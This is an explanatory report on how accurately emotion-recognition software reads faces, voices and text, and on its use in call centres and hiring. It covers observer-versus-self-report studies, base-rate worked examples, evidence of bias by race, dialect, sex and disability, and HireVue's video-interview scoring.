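A few studies have collected observers' labels and self-reports for the same material. The one closest to call-centre work is *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025). The researchers had 179 people play customers of airlines, online shops and similar companies in written chats with what the participants believed was a chatbot. People were typing the replies, under instructions to steer each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending. Each participant later labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same 838 messages.

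The outsiders agreed with each other fairly well, scoring 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. Their average agreement with the participants was 0.21. Of the messages that either an outsider or the participant labelled as anger, the two sides agreed on only 23%. The outsiders agreed almost perfectly (0.96) about which messages expressed gratitude, probably because customers type "thank you", but in 56% of the cases where somebody applied that label, only the outsider did. Many customers were apparently just being polite. By contrast, in more than 70% of the cases where somebody reported fear or relief, only the participant did.

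*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in social media posts. The researchers collected a total of 729 posts from 123 Americans, who ticked the emotions each of their own posts expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six people and five language models labelled every post. The researchers scored the labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the author's emotions that a labeller finds with the share of the labeller's answers that are right. People of the same age group, gender and race as the author averaged 0.32, and people who differed on at least two of these averaged 0.28.

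The language models averaged 0.40, better than either group. They found about half of the emotions the posts' authors had ticked, but only 38% of the labels they gave matched the authors' choices. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their makers have since replaced. Newer models may score higher, but none can detect a feeling that left no trace in the post.

The starkest result comes from a study of speech, *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026). The researchers trained models on the podcast listeners' labels and tested them on recorded monologues, whose speakers had rated their own valence and arousal straight afterwards. They used a score that is 1 when predictions and ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. A model that worked from the sound scored 0.48 against other listeners' ratings of arousal but only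 0.03 against the speakers' own. The speakers' valence ratings were more predictable, and most of the models scored between 0.26 and 0.34 on them.

Human listeners had the same trouble as the models. Their ratings of arousal in these monologues didn't agree with the speakers' own (−0.04), and their ratings of valence agreed modestly (0.30). Software trained to imitate listeners will tend to repeat their mistakes. This is a problem for call-centre products because pitch, loudness and speed are mainly signs of arousal.

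Results were much better on IEMOCAP, where the actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings. Listeners' ratings of valence agreed with the actors' at 0.78. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that the timing of the self-ratings explains the difference from the monologues. A person who watches their own recording becomes partly an observer and can infer from their raised voice that they must have been angry.

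Accuracy also depends on how much the subject matters to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how personally significant each passage was to the speaker. For passages at the highest level, one model's predictions of valence in the monologues scored 0.8 against the speakers' own reports. At the two lowest levels, the scores fell to about zero. So software may do quite well when someone is describing a divorce, but it would probably do much worse on most of what an agent says on a call, which concerns policy numbers and delivery dates.

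### Faces: from 2020 to 2026

Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) carried out the most useful early test of commercial products in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*. They ran eight face classifiers on 937 short videos and had 14 people watch the same videos. In 467 videos, a psychologist had told the person which emotion to portray. The other 470 showed students reacting spontaneously to scenes from films and television, and the creators of the database had decided which emotion each student was showing. Neither set was labelled using people's own reports of what they felt.

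The human viewers chose the expected label for 72% of the videos. The classifiers averaged 54%, ranging from 48% to 62%. Guessing among six emotions would give about 17%. The two best products came close to the human viewers on posed expressions, but most products did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. MorphCast, which the Atlantic journalist later tried on herself, scored 49% in the version tested, and Affectiva's product scored 50%.

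Happiness accounted for 196 of the spontaneous videos and anger for only three. A product could therefore have missed every spontaneous display of anger without visibly lowering its overall score, even though anger is one of the emotions employers are most likely to look for.

Other tests from this period show how much accuracy depends on the expressions used. *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* compared three products with human raters. On standardised faces, FaceReader did better than the humans, while Face++ and Microsoft's Azure did worse. Dupré and colleagues describe an earlier test of a program, CERT, which recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. People recognised 88% of the intense expressions and 79% of the subtle ones. Employees in a meeting are much more likely to make subtle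 expressions than stereotypical ones.

General-purpose AI models that accept images as well as text can now label the emotion in a face when asked, although nobody built them specifically for that task. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested them on standard face datasets, and four, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the datasets' labels more than 60% of the time overall. Some exceeded 70% on the two easier datasets, RAF-DB and FERPlus, but the best models reached only about 50% on AffectNet and SFEW. The researchers traced most of the leading models' errors to blurry images, which are also common on video calls. Although SFEW is described as a "wild" dataset, it consists of film stills of actors. None of these percentages cleanly measures performance on spontaneous faces.

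An October 2026 study by Hallmen and colleagues suggests that earlier tests had underrated general-purpose models. The EmoNet-Face-HQ paper had concluded that these models were on average no better than guessing. But its instructions required models to list exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to make up another 22. On the same portraits, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about zero with those instructions and 0.43 with different ones.

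Hallmen and colleagues used a simpler method, asking eleven fairly small, freely downloadable models about one emotion at a time, in the form "Does this face express anger?" They recorded the probability that the model assigned to "yes" rather than its written answer. On the five emotions where experts agree most, the models' average agreement with an individual expert was 0.55, compared with 0.47 between two experts. All eleven models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did. The average of three experts' ratings predicted the fourth expert's better than a single expert's ratings did, at 0.56, and only one model exceeded that. Hume Face, a commercial product, scored 0.46, about level with a single expert.

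Software can therefore now match people at judging how a still face looks, at least for generated portraits and the clearer emotions. The new way of asking helped less on photographs of real people posing, where the gain was small and varied between models. The experts' ratings don't measure what anyone felt, so this progress would not have helped Marek.

### Voices and gestures

The main recent test on natural speech is a competition that Interspeech, a speech-technology conference, held in 2025 with more than 324 hours of podcast recordings. The organisers chose podcasts over acted speech for realistic conditions. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) reports that 93 research teams took part and that their models clearly improved on the baselines. The test for naming emotions used 3,200 clips, split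 equally among eight emotions (*MATER*, 2025), so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The winning system, described in *MEDUSA*, was right 43% of the time. Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) built it by combining 14 models, most of which used both the sound and an automatic transcript. They trained it on how the listeners' votes had split, rather than only on the winning label. When they left the vote split out of the training of four of the models, performance fell by about 8% on average, which suggests that disagreement between listeners contains information and isn't just carelessness. The other leading entries scored only slightly lower than the winner, including a single model from Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) that beat more than 95% of the submissions.

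The 43% is hard to compare with human performance, because Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues give no score for a human listener on the same clips. Given how often the podcast listeners disagree, one listener would also miss the majority's choice fairly often. Rare emotions such as contempt counted as much as neutral speech, which made the test harder than a typical hour of calls. But *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) explains that the organisers left out clips on which the listeners couldn't agree. Leaving them out made the test easier, because software in a call centre has to score ambiguous speech as well.

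In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026) tested three older Gemini models on acted clips, 36 of gestures and 42 of voices. People identified the intended emotion from gestures 77% of the time, and the best model did so 71% of the time. From tone of voice, people were right 45% of the time and the best model 47%, a difference small enough to be chance. A supervisor who judged calls by tone alone would often be wrong too.

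The gesture results also show how an average can hide a serious weakness. The best model did better than people on positive gestures (85% to 76%) but much worse on negative ones (59% to 77%). None of the three models ever recognised "hurt" from a gesture, and they often labelled fear as shame and sadness as disgust.

### What vendors' figures can show

Dupré and colleagues noted in 2020 that independent, peer-reviewed tests of commercial face classifiers were few and mostly used posed expressions. Outsiders have since tested some products. Hallmen and colleagues, for example, tested Hume Face, but on generated portraits. None of the studies described above recorded employees during ordinary work and compared the software's output with how the employees said they felt. The customer-service chats come closest, but their participants were playing customers.

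Vendors' statements can sound more relevant than they are. Observe.ai's figure of 10 million hours of training calls doesn't measure how often its program is right. A face-analysis company can truthfully cite a high score on posed photographs. Dupré and colleagues list published results of 89% for FaceReader and 97% for Facet on such photographs, but in their own test, on videos of faces, half of them showing spontaneous expressions, the same two product lines scored 57% and 62%. *Multimodal Sensing-Enabled Large Language Models for Automated Emotional Regulation*, a review, reports that systems combining several signals often score above 80% in the laboratory and generally do worse outside it.

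*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six language models averaged 81% on five standard tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. These tests cover emotional situations in general, such as how a person would probably feel after a colleague takes credit for their work. Knowing that most people would be angry takes skill, but it doesn't establish that a particular employee is angry now.

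A useful validation study would use recordings from the kind of workplace where the employer plans to install the software, with the same microphones and the same mix of routine and difficult conversations. It would ask workers how they felt, promise that their managers would never see the answers, and report errors at the cut-off the employer will use. A single accuracy figure would not be enough, because the share of the software's flags that are wrong also depends on how common the emotion is.

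### A thousand calls

Suppose a call centre runs a detector for hostile calls on 1,000 calls, of which 50 are truly hostile. The detector flags 80% of the hostile calls (its hit rate) and 10% of the others (its false-alarm rate). Both rates are generous assumptions given the results above. The detector flags 40 of the 50 hostile calls and 95 of the 950 others.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
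|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged calls, 95 are not hostile, so about 70% of the flags are wrong. As with the scowls in job interviews, most flags are wrong because the emotion is rare; only 50 of the 1,000 calls are hostile. The vendor could advertise the detector as 89.5% accurate, since it classifies 895 calls correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

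The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of calls that are hostile. If 250 of the 1,000 calls were hostile, the same detector would flag 200 of them and 75 others, so only 27% of its flags would be wrong. A vendor that tests on equal numbers of hostile and friendly calls will therefore see a far smaller share of wrong flags than its customers do. Real base rates are hard to find. In Labat and colleagues' chats, annotators labelled 7.2% of customers' messages as angry, and at that rate about 62% of the flags would be wrong. The rate for ordinary customers may well be lower, because most of the angry messages came from conversations that the researchers had steered towards a bad ending.

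The employer can raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms, but the detector will miss more hostile calls. Suppose a stricter setting reduces the number of hostile calls caught from 40 to 20 and cuts the false-alarm rate to 2%. The detector now flags 39 calls, of which 19 are mistakes, and misses 30 hostile ones. To catch 80% of hostile calls and be right in nine flags out of ten, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

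Whether 70% wrong flags is tolerable depends on what the employer does with them. Ifländer and colleagues distinguish systems whose output informs a person's decision from those whose output triggers an automatic response. A supervisor who played back all 135 flagged calls would find 40 hostile ones, compared with about seven in 135 calls chosen at random, so the detector is quite useful for that purpose. If the flags go straight into agents' quality scores, 95 calls count against them by mistake.

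Averaging over many calls helps less than one might expect. An agent who takes 60 calls, none of them hostile, will get about six false flags. If these occur at random, roughly one such agent in seven will get nine or more, the number at which Dana's name turned red. That sort of luck would even out over several months, but many false alarms have a lasting cause, such as a bad headset or a hoarse voice, so the same agent gets them week after week.

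## Which workers are misread more often

Bias here means errors that fall unevenly between groups of people, such as men and women or native and non-native speakers. A crackling phone line can spoil anyone's score, so the error it produces is random rather than biased. An agent whose accent causes false alarms will keep getting them, whereas false alarms caused by a bad headset stop when it is replaced.

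Groups of workers can score differently even when the software is unbiased. If the older agents in a call centre mostly work on the complaints line, they will get more hostile calls, and accurate software will flag more of their calls. People may also express the same feeling differently. Suppose agents from one region speak loudly when they are enjoying a conversation. Software that measures their voices as loud is correct, but it is biased if it interprets the loudness as anger.

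### Two groups with the same average

Suppose a call centre tests its hostile-call detector on 1,000 calls from each of two groups of agents, and 50 calls in each set are hostile. The detector identifies 80% of the hostile calls in both sets, but it wrongly flags 6% of the non-hostile calls from the first group and 14% from the second.

| | First group | Second group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile calls flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
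| Other calls flagged by mistake | 57 | 133 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 59% | 77% | 70% |
| Calls classified correctly | 93.3% | 85.7% | 89.5% |

The detector wrongly flags 133 calls in the second group and 57 in the first. A vendor that reported only the average false-alarm rate of 10%, shown in the last column, would be accurate but would leave out this difference.

The gap matters more when a manager counts flags per person. If agents each handle 60 calls, none of them hostile, and false alarms occur at random within each group, about 1% of agents in the first group will get at least nine flags, the number at which Dana's name turned red, compared with about 47% in the second group.

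### Where uneven errors come from

One source of these differences is who appears in the training data. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) examined four collections of everyday photographs that researchers commonly use to train face software. About 59% of the people in them appeared to be White, 8% Black and 2% Indian, and only 1% appeared to be over 54. These figures are estimates, because Hosseini and colleagues guessed each person's age, sex and race with a program, which makes mistakes.

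Emotion labels can also be unevenly distributed between men and women. By the same estimates, men make up 62% of the faces in these collections but about four-fifths of those labelled angry. Women make up 38% of the faces but nearly half of those labelled happy. A model trained on these pictures can improve its score by treating a male face as slight evidence of anger, so it could unfairly read a concentrating man as angry.

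Labellers are another source of bias, because they bring their own expectations. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1976 experiment in which adults watched identical reactions from infants. They tended to call the reaction anger if told the infant was a boy, and fear if told it was a girl. If labellers do this with training clips, the AI learns to treat their stereotype as correct, and a test that relies on similar labellers won't reveal the error.

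Bias can also come from the features developers choose. Women's voices are on average higher than men's, so a model that uses pitch in hertz, without comparing it to the speaker's usual pitch, may confuse a person's ordinary voice with a raised one.

Finally, labelling emotions means treating some group's norms as the standard. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, give the example of "You're a fool", which White Americans may take as an insult but which often signals banter among African Americans. A labeller who doesn't know the custom will probably choose "anger".

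### Basketball portraits and a later audit

The best-known test of racial bias in emotion inference used portraits of 400 professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran the portraits through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Rhue chose the players because they were all men of similar age and build, wore similar clothes, and looked at the camera (*Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, The Conversation). On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as White players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous.

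Rhue compared players with similar smiles, because Black players might have smiled less in their portraits. Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is White, had almost the same smile score from Face++ (48.7 and 48.1 out of 100). But the service rated Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry, and Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry. Microsoft's service rated both men as more than 90% happy, but it rated Collison as slightly contemptuous and Hayward as not contemptuous at all.

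Face++ gave Black players higher anger scores however much they smiled. Microsoft's service gave them higher contempt scores when their expressions were ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. A Black employee could therefore have avoided Microsoft's error by smiling broadly all day, but that would be an extra demand and would not have closed the gap on Face++.

Nobody asked the players how they felt, so the study shows that the services treated similar smiles unequally, but not how often either service misread a feeling. The study matched players on their smiles but not on other facial movements, such as lowered brows, which may have differed between players. The results concern the two products as they were in 2018, before Microsoft decided to retire its emotion recognition.

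*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, a later audit, used different models and more groups. It applied two face models to photographs in which annotators had recorded each person's apparent race. In a sample of faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 23% of White people were smiling, compared with 33% of Black people, 36% of East Asian people and 38% of Southeast Asian people. For Latino and Middle Eastern people, the difference from White people was small enough to be chance.

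Many others had no visible expression. Together, smiling and expressionless faces account for 56% of the negative labels on White faces, 84% on Black faces and 89% on Indian faces. But these are shares of the negative labels, not false-alarm rates. If one group's photographs included more smiling people, a larger share of that group's negative labels would fall on smiles even if the model were unbiased. The audit therefore supports Rhue's finding but doesn't show how much more often a Black employee would be misread.

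### Dialect and written messages

The strongest recent evidence concerns text and comes from Dorn and colleagues, who studied African American Vernacular English (AAVE). AAVE has its own grammar and vocabulary; "they be", for example, describes something that people do habitually. The researchers scored 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles for features of AAVE and chose 875, about half of them rich in those features. Three African American speakers of AAVE decided the correct labels for that half. A larger group, most of whom didn't speak AAVE, labelled the rest.

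SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few or no AAVE features and in 60% of those rich in them. GPT-4o mini made far fewer false alarms overall but was no fairer, at least in relative terms. Its false-alarm rate for anger was 2.8 times as high on AAVE tweets, and it missed joy in them four times as often. The four strongest models all had anger false-alarm rates more than twice as high on AAVE, a ratio similar to that of the 14% and 6% in the call-centre example.

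The gap probably didn't arise because different labellers judged the two halves. The AAVE speakers marked more anger than the other labellers did, which should have reduced the number of false alarms. A more serious limit is that three people can't represent all speakers of a dialect. SpanEmo's rates are also high partly because the researchers counted any emotion scoring at least 0.05 as present, and an employer would probably choose a stricter cut-off.

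The tweets date from 2010 to 2014 and are not work messages. The models' labels followed swear words and slurs more closely than the AAVE speakers' labels did, and people presumably swear less in an email to their manager, so the gap at work could be smaller. But transcription errors could widen it on phone calls. Dorn and colleagues cite research showing that Zoom's automatic captions are significantly worse on AAVE.

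### Accent, language, sex and age

Evidence on accents is much thinner. In *A Case Study on the Independence of Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021), software recognised 85% of the emotions that 11 native speakers of Bangla acted in English, and 93% in another collection of English speech. But the two collections differ in more than accent, so the eight-point difference could have several causes.

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) controlled the speakers' words better. It tested 12 language models that accept sound, using recordings of real people. The speakers in each comparison said the same sentences or read the same passage, so any consistent difference between groups had to come from their voices. In one task, the model played a senior HR manager and judged the speaker's competence, interaction style, cultural fit and pay. In another, it suggested hobbies.

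The researchers measured how much the answers differed between groups, from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). The average difference between men and women was 14 for hobbies, with cooking and yoga appearing more often in answers for women, but 1.9 for the job review. Between speakers of different native languages, the average difference was 12.3 for hobbies and 2.3 for the review. One model, DeSTA, showed much larger differences on the review, at 7.1 by sex and 9.5 by native language.

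The low averages are only somewhat reassuring for employers, because the recordings weren't real interview answers and gave the models little to assess. Four of the models scored exactly zero for native language in the job review, which suggests they gave nearly everyone the same result. The study also measured descriptions of the speakers rather than emotion labels, so it can't show whose anger or enthusiasm a model would misread.

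*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models label emotions in television dialogue in English, German and Japanese. From sound alone, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini audio model was right 49% of the time in English and 40% in Japanese. Kimi-Audio's accuracy fell from 55% to 27%. However, the researchers reused the English dialogue's emotion labels, which may not fit the Japanese version if an actor played a line differently.

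The same study found that differences in accuracy between male and female speakers varied by model and language. Voxtral-Mini-3B's accuracy differed by nearly eight points between the sexes in English and by 1.4 points in Japanese. Adding a transcript reduced its average gap across the three languages but widened GPT-4o mini's. The published figures give the size of each gap but not which sex the model misread more, so they don't support a general claim that emotion inference disadvantages either sex. One of the smallest gaps from sound alone, 1.1 points, came from a model that was right only 25% of the time and misread both sexes about equally often.

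*How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) reports that a speech model recognised acted emotions about equally well from teenagers and adults, in Danish and English. This result is little evidence about older workers. The face collections include almost no one over 54, which is a good reason to expect more errors on older faces, but it doesn't measure those errors.

### Disability, autism and culture

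A model can fail badly on people unlike those in its training data, such as people with facial palsy, which weakens or paralyses muscles of the face. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* summarises an experiment by Xu and colleagues with pictures of 45 patients showing six basic emotions. The model recognised 24% of the expressions, not much better than the 17% expected from guessing. After the researchers trained it on faces with palsy, it recognised 67%, but it still did worse on severe palsy (62%) than on mild palsy (72%).

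People make similar mistakes. *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis* reports that conversation partners attribute negative emotions to people with facial palsy even when those people are smiling. Adding the faces of people with facial palsy to a dataset will therefore help only if the labels come from the patients or from a record of the expression they intended.

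Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement and makes the voice quieter and flatter, so an engaged employee who has it could easily get a low score for enthusiasm. Call-centre products measure pauses and speech rate, so they could misread a person who stutters, who may pause or repeat sounds while calm. These are predictions based on how the software works. The experiment with palsy patients makes them plausible, but its numbers don't apply to other conditions.

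Much the same reasoning applies to autism. Many autistic people make less eye contact than others expect, or use expressions and intonation that non-autistic people find hard to interpret. If non-autistic people label the training data, the software will probably repeat their misreadings. None of the audits above reports results for autistic people separately, so they can't show how large the effect is. Autistic people also differ widely from one another, so a correction based on a group average could make the readings worse for some of them.

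The best evidence on cultural differences is still the study in which viewers in Japan and the West differed in how strongly they moved their faces, even when they reported similar feelings. It did not compare a workplace product's error rates in the two places. An employer that uses the same cut-off for offices in Osaka and Chicago would need that comparison.

### Language models and imagined people

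Some studies of bias in language models don't involve the people who might be misread. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write short scenes that implied an emotion, then asked Llama 3.1 405B to name the emotion while speaking as a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman or someone with a low income. This test shows how the model portrays a group's judgement of a scene, but it cannot show how accurately the model would read a real member of that group.

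The portrayals were often stereotyped. Given the persona of a physically disabled person, Llama answered "frustration" for 26.5% of all scenes. Given an Asian persona, it tended to label negative emotions as "shame". Its accuracy was lower for Black, female and low-income personas than for White, male and high-income ones, and lowest for personas that were Black, female and low-income at once.

Okawa and colleagues also gave some of the scenes to 60 real people, who made some similar mistakes. Black participants, like Llama's Black personas, were more likely to mistake fear for anger. But only 16 participants were Black and two were Asian, and the experiment tested how participants read emotions in written scenes, not how their own emotions were read. The stereotypes could affect an employee if a model knew the employee's background and used it to infer their emotions, but the experiment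 doesn't test whether that happens.

Herbert and colleagues came closer to answering that question. They swapped the gender of the person described in 1,000 machine-written photo captions and asked six language models to choose from 26 emotions. If the models relied on gender stereotypes, the swap should have changed how often they chose each emotion. Only four of the 155 comparisons between men and women were statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, none of them for GPT-5 mini, while chance alone would produce about eight.

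The paper is presented as a study of gender bias, but its table shows very little. The comparison could still miss some bias because it uses totals, which would stay the same if swapping the gender added "anger" to some captions and removed it from as many others. The models were also given only text, so the result doesn't show whether they are biased when they analyse a voice or a face.

### What retraining and separate testing can repair

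New data helps most when a group is missing from the old data, as people with facial palsy were, and less when the labels are wrong or a group is paired too often with one emotion. Teye, Missah and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, added about 1,000 Ghanaian pictures to a standard face dataset. About a third of the new faces showed disgust and only 75 were happy, so the additions could teach a model to associate African faces with disgust. The accuracy figures combine all groups, so they don't show whether the model read Ghanaians' emotions more accurately.

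Dorn and colleagues also tested Latimer, a GPT-based model whose developers had trained it further on oral histories, folk tales and community publications. Its false-alarm rate for anger was 2.6 times as high on AAVE, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o mini. The extra training seems to have narrowed the gap slightly, but most of it remained.

Developers can also train a model to rely less on who is speaking. *CO-VADA* (2025) describes a way to do this by converting some training recordings into other voices. The method narrowed the gap in hit rates between groups from 27.8 to 23.3 percentage points without reducing overall performance. For anger, however, the gap between men and women fell only from 27.7 to 27.0 points.

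Pang and colleagues added a penalty for unequal errors between the sexes. The strongest fixed penalty halved the average gap, from 5.0 to 2.5 points, but reduced accuracy from 46% to 29%. A version that adjusted the penalty during training reached 54% accuracy with a gap of 4.3 points. Some of the difficulty may come from the models' design. Hosseini and colleagues compared seven face models and found the most bias in ViT and CLIP, which were often at least as accurate as the others.

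Testing each group separately would reveal the false-alarm rates of 6% and 14% in the call-centre example. The employer could then raise the cut-off for the second group until its rate also fell to 6%, so that the detector wrongly flagged 76 fewer calls. But if the stricter cut-off also lowered the group's hit rate from 80% to 60%, the detector would catch 30 of its hostile calls, compared with 40 of the first group's. The employer would also have to enter each agent's group into the software.

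Even when error rates are equal, flags can be less reliable for one group than for another, because the groups can differ in how often their calls are hostile. If both groups had a 6% false-alarm rate and an 80% hit rate, but a quarter of the second group's calls were hostile, only 18% of its flags would be wrong, compared with 59% in the first group. A manager who treated all flags alike would be harder on the first group than the evidence justified.

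Per-group tests also need enough people, as well as enough recordings. Results from a thousand calls by five agents mostly reflect those five agents. Lin and colleagues allowed for this by treating each speaker, rather than each clip, as the unit in their statistical test. An employer with 200 agents might have four who are autistic and two with Parkinson's disease, some of whom haven't told anyone at work. A per-group test couldn't measure the error rate for either group with any confidence.

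## How misreadings affect hiring

Job applicants rarely get to explain themselves when software misreads their emotions. Employers that reject people after a recorded interview usually don't meet them, so they don't find out whether the software misjudged anyone. With a current employee, a supervisor who doubts a flag on a call can play the call back and ask the employee about it the next day.

### From a recorded answer to a rejection

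In a recorded interview, the applicant talks to a camera with nobody on the other end. The platform presents a question, allows some time to prepare and records the answer. HireVue, a Utah company, sells one of the best-known platforms. *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed on behalf of a rejected applicant, describes how HireVue's automated scoring can work. One program transcribes the answers, a second interprets the text, and a third scores the applicant on job competencies.

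Some HireVue assessments once scored candidates' facial expressions as well as their language. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score and language made up the rest. MIT Technology Review describes the result as an "employability score" that is compared with other applicants' scores. An employer can use this score to rank applicants or to set a cut-off.

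Suppose Joan applies for a job at a travel agency and gets 78 out of 100 for what she says. She frowns while she thinks, so the software gives her expressions 60 instead of the 75 she would have got with a relaxed face. If expressions count for a fifth of the total, she ends up with 74.4 instead of 77.4, and the agency rejects her because its cut-off is 75. Nobody there decided to turn away people who frown, and the recruiter may see only her total.

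Ranking applicants can do similar damage. Suppose 300 people apply, and their scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds score between 60 and 80. Losing three points moves Joan from about 69th place to 99th. If the agency interviews the top 80, somebody else gets her place. The agency still fills all its interview slots, so it has no reason to suspect a mistake.

A misreading does more harm when the software screens applicants first. At Airtame, where Gray worked, applicants who did well at the video stage went on to a skills test and then a live interview, according to an article that Downes excerpts. An applicant rejected at the video stage because of a misreading never takes the skills test, which might have corrected the impression.

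Applicants seldom learn that a misreading has affected their application. EPIC reported that HireVue did not show applicants their scores or the factors behind them. Rejection emails usually give no reason. In its comments to the Dutch regulator, EPIC added that people often don't know an automated system has screened them. To dispute her score, an applicant would need to know not only the total but also how much of it came from her face and how the software had read her face.

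### What three points cost a group

Joan's frown might not recur in her next interview. But suppose the software lowers one group's scores by an average of three points, perhaps because its training data included few people like them. With correct readings, this group would have scored as well as the other applicants. Instead, the group averages 67 and the others average 70. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. At a cut-off of 75, 31% of the other applicants pass, compared with 21% of the misread group.

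Federal agencies in the United States adopted a rule of thumb for such differences in 1978. Under this four-fifths guideline, they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure works to one group's disadvantage. Here the ratio is 0.69, so the procedure falls short. The result depends heavily on where the employer sets the cut-off, although the software's error is the same each time:

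| Cut-off | Other applicants who pass | Misread group who pass | Ratio | Passes lost per 1,000 misread applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 84% | 76% | 0.90 | 83 |
| 75 | 31% | 21% | 0.69 | 97 |
| 85 | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.54 | 31 |

With a cut-off of 60, the employer comfortably meets the guideline, yet the misreading wrongly fails 83 people in every 1,000, nearly as many as at 75. A cut-off of 85 gives the worst ratio of the three, but the misreading wrongly fails far fewer people because few would have passed anyway. An employer that checks only the ratio could therefore overlook many wrongly rejected people.

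Under the guideline, a low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination or show whether the face score, the transcript or something else caused the gap. The guideline covers race, sex and ethnic origin but not disability. It is also unreliable when few people apply. If only ten people from the misread group apply, about two will pass when three should have, a difference that could easily be chance.

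After EPIC's complaint about HireVue, a law firm writing in the National Law Review advised employers to run adverse-impact analyses and prepare a validation study, which tests whether scores predict job performance. In March 2025, HR Dive reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, had withdrawn its documents on AI. Those laws still applied, and an employer could be liable for a tool it had bought from another company.

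### What vendors promise

Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services*, studied how vendors market these products. They first searched a business directory for terms such as "emotion AI", but this missed companies they already knew about. The directory listed Retorio, a Munich start-up, under "Artificial Intelligence" and "Machine Learning", and the company's website offered "behavioral analytics AI" that revealed soft skills. An applicant who looked up such software before an interview could easily miss what it did. The researchers instead read the websites of 3,195 vendors of personnel software between May and July 2021, and found 229, about 7%, that claimed to infer candidates' emotions or related states for use in hiring.

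The vendors promised to make hiring more accurate, find candidates who fit the company, and determine whether candidates were being authentic. One of them, ZappyHire, advertised that its video interviews would improve hiring accuracy by 72%. Such a figure means little unless the vendor explains what counts as an accurate hire and how it measured the improvement.

Many of the vendors called their software objective. Roemmich and colleagues point out that the claim was that the software assesses every candidate by the same steps, not that its inferences are correct. Software can apply the same steps to every candidate and still be biased, for example by taking three points from everyone with a certain accent.

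Vendors are responding to a real weakness in ordinary interviews. Research that Roemmich and colleagues cite suggests that interviewers look for people who excite them, and that employers treat the interviewer's feelings as the most important factor in judging a candidate. But in a live interview, the candidate can also read the interviewer's feelings and respond to them. A candidate who sees the interviewer look puzzled can explain an answer again, and one who senses enthusiasm can ask for a higher salary. Joan could not respond in this way because she got no sign that the software had marked her down for frowning.

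The study covers what vendors claimed in 2021. It can't show how many employers bought the products or whether all 229 worked as advertised on their websites, and Roemmich and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misclassified some.

### HireVue drops facial analysis

EPIC filed its complaint against HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, on 6 November 2019. At the time, HireVue said it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each video, including a candidate's intonation, inflection and emotions. It claimed to measure cognitive ability, psychological traits, emotional intelligence and social aptitudes.

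According to EPIC, more than 700 employers used HireVue's assessments. MIT Technology Review reported that more than 100 companies used the scoring algorithm, on over a million applicants. The two company figures may be compatible, because HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said in 2021 that only about 20% of customers used the automated scoring, which would be about 140 of 700. The other customers had people watch the videos.

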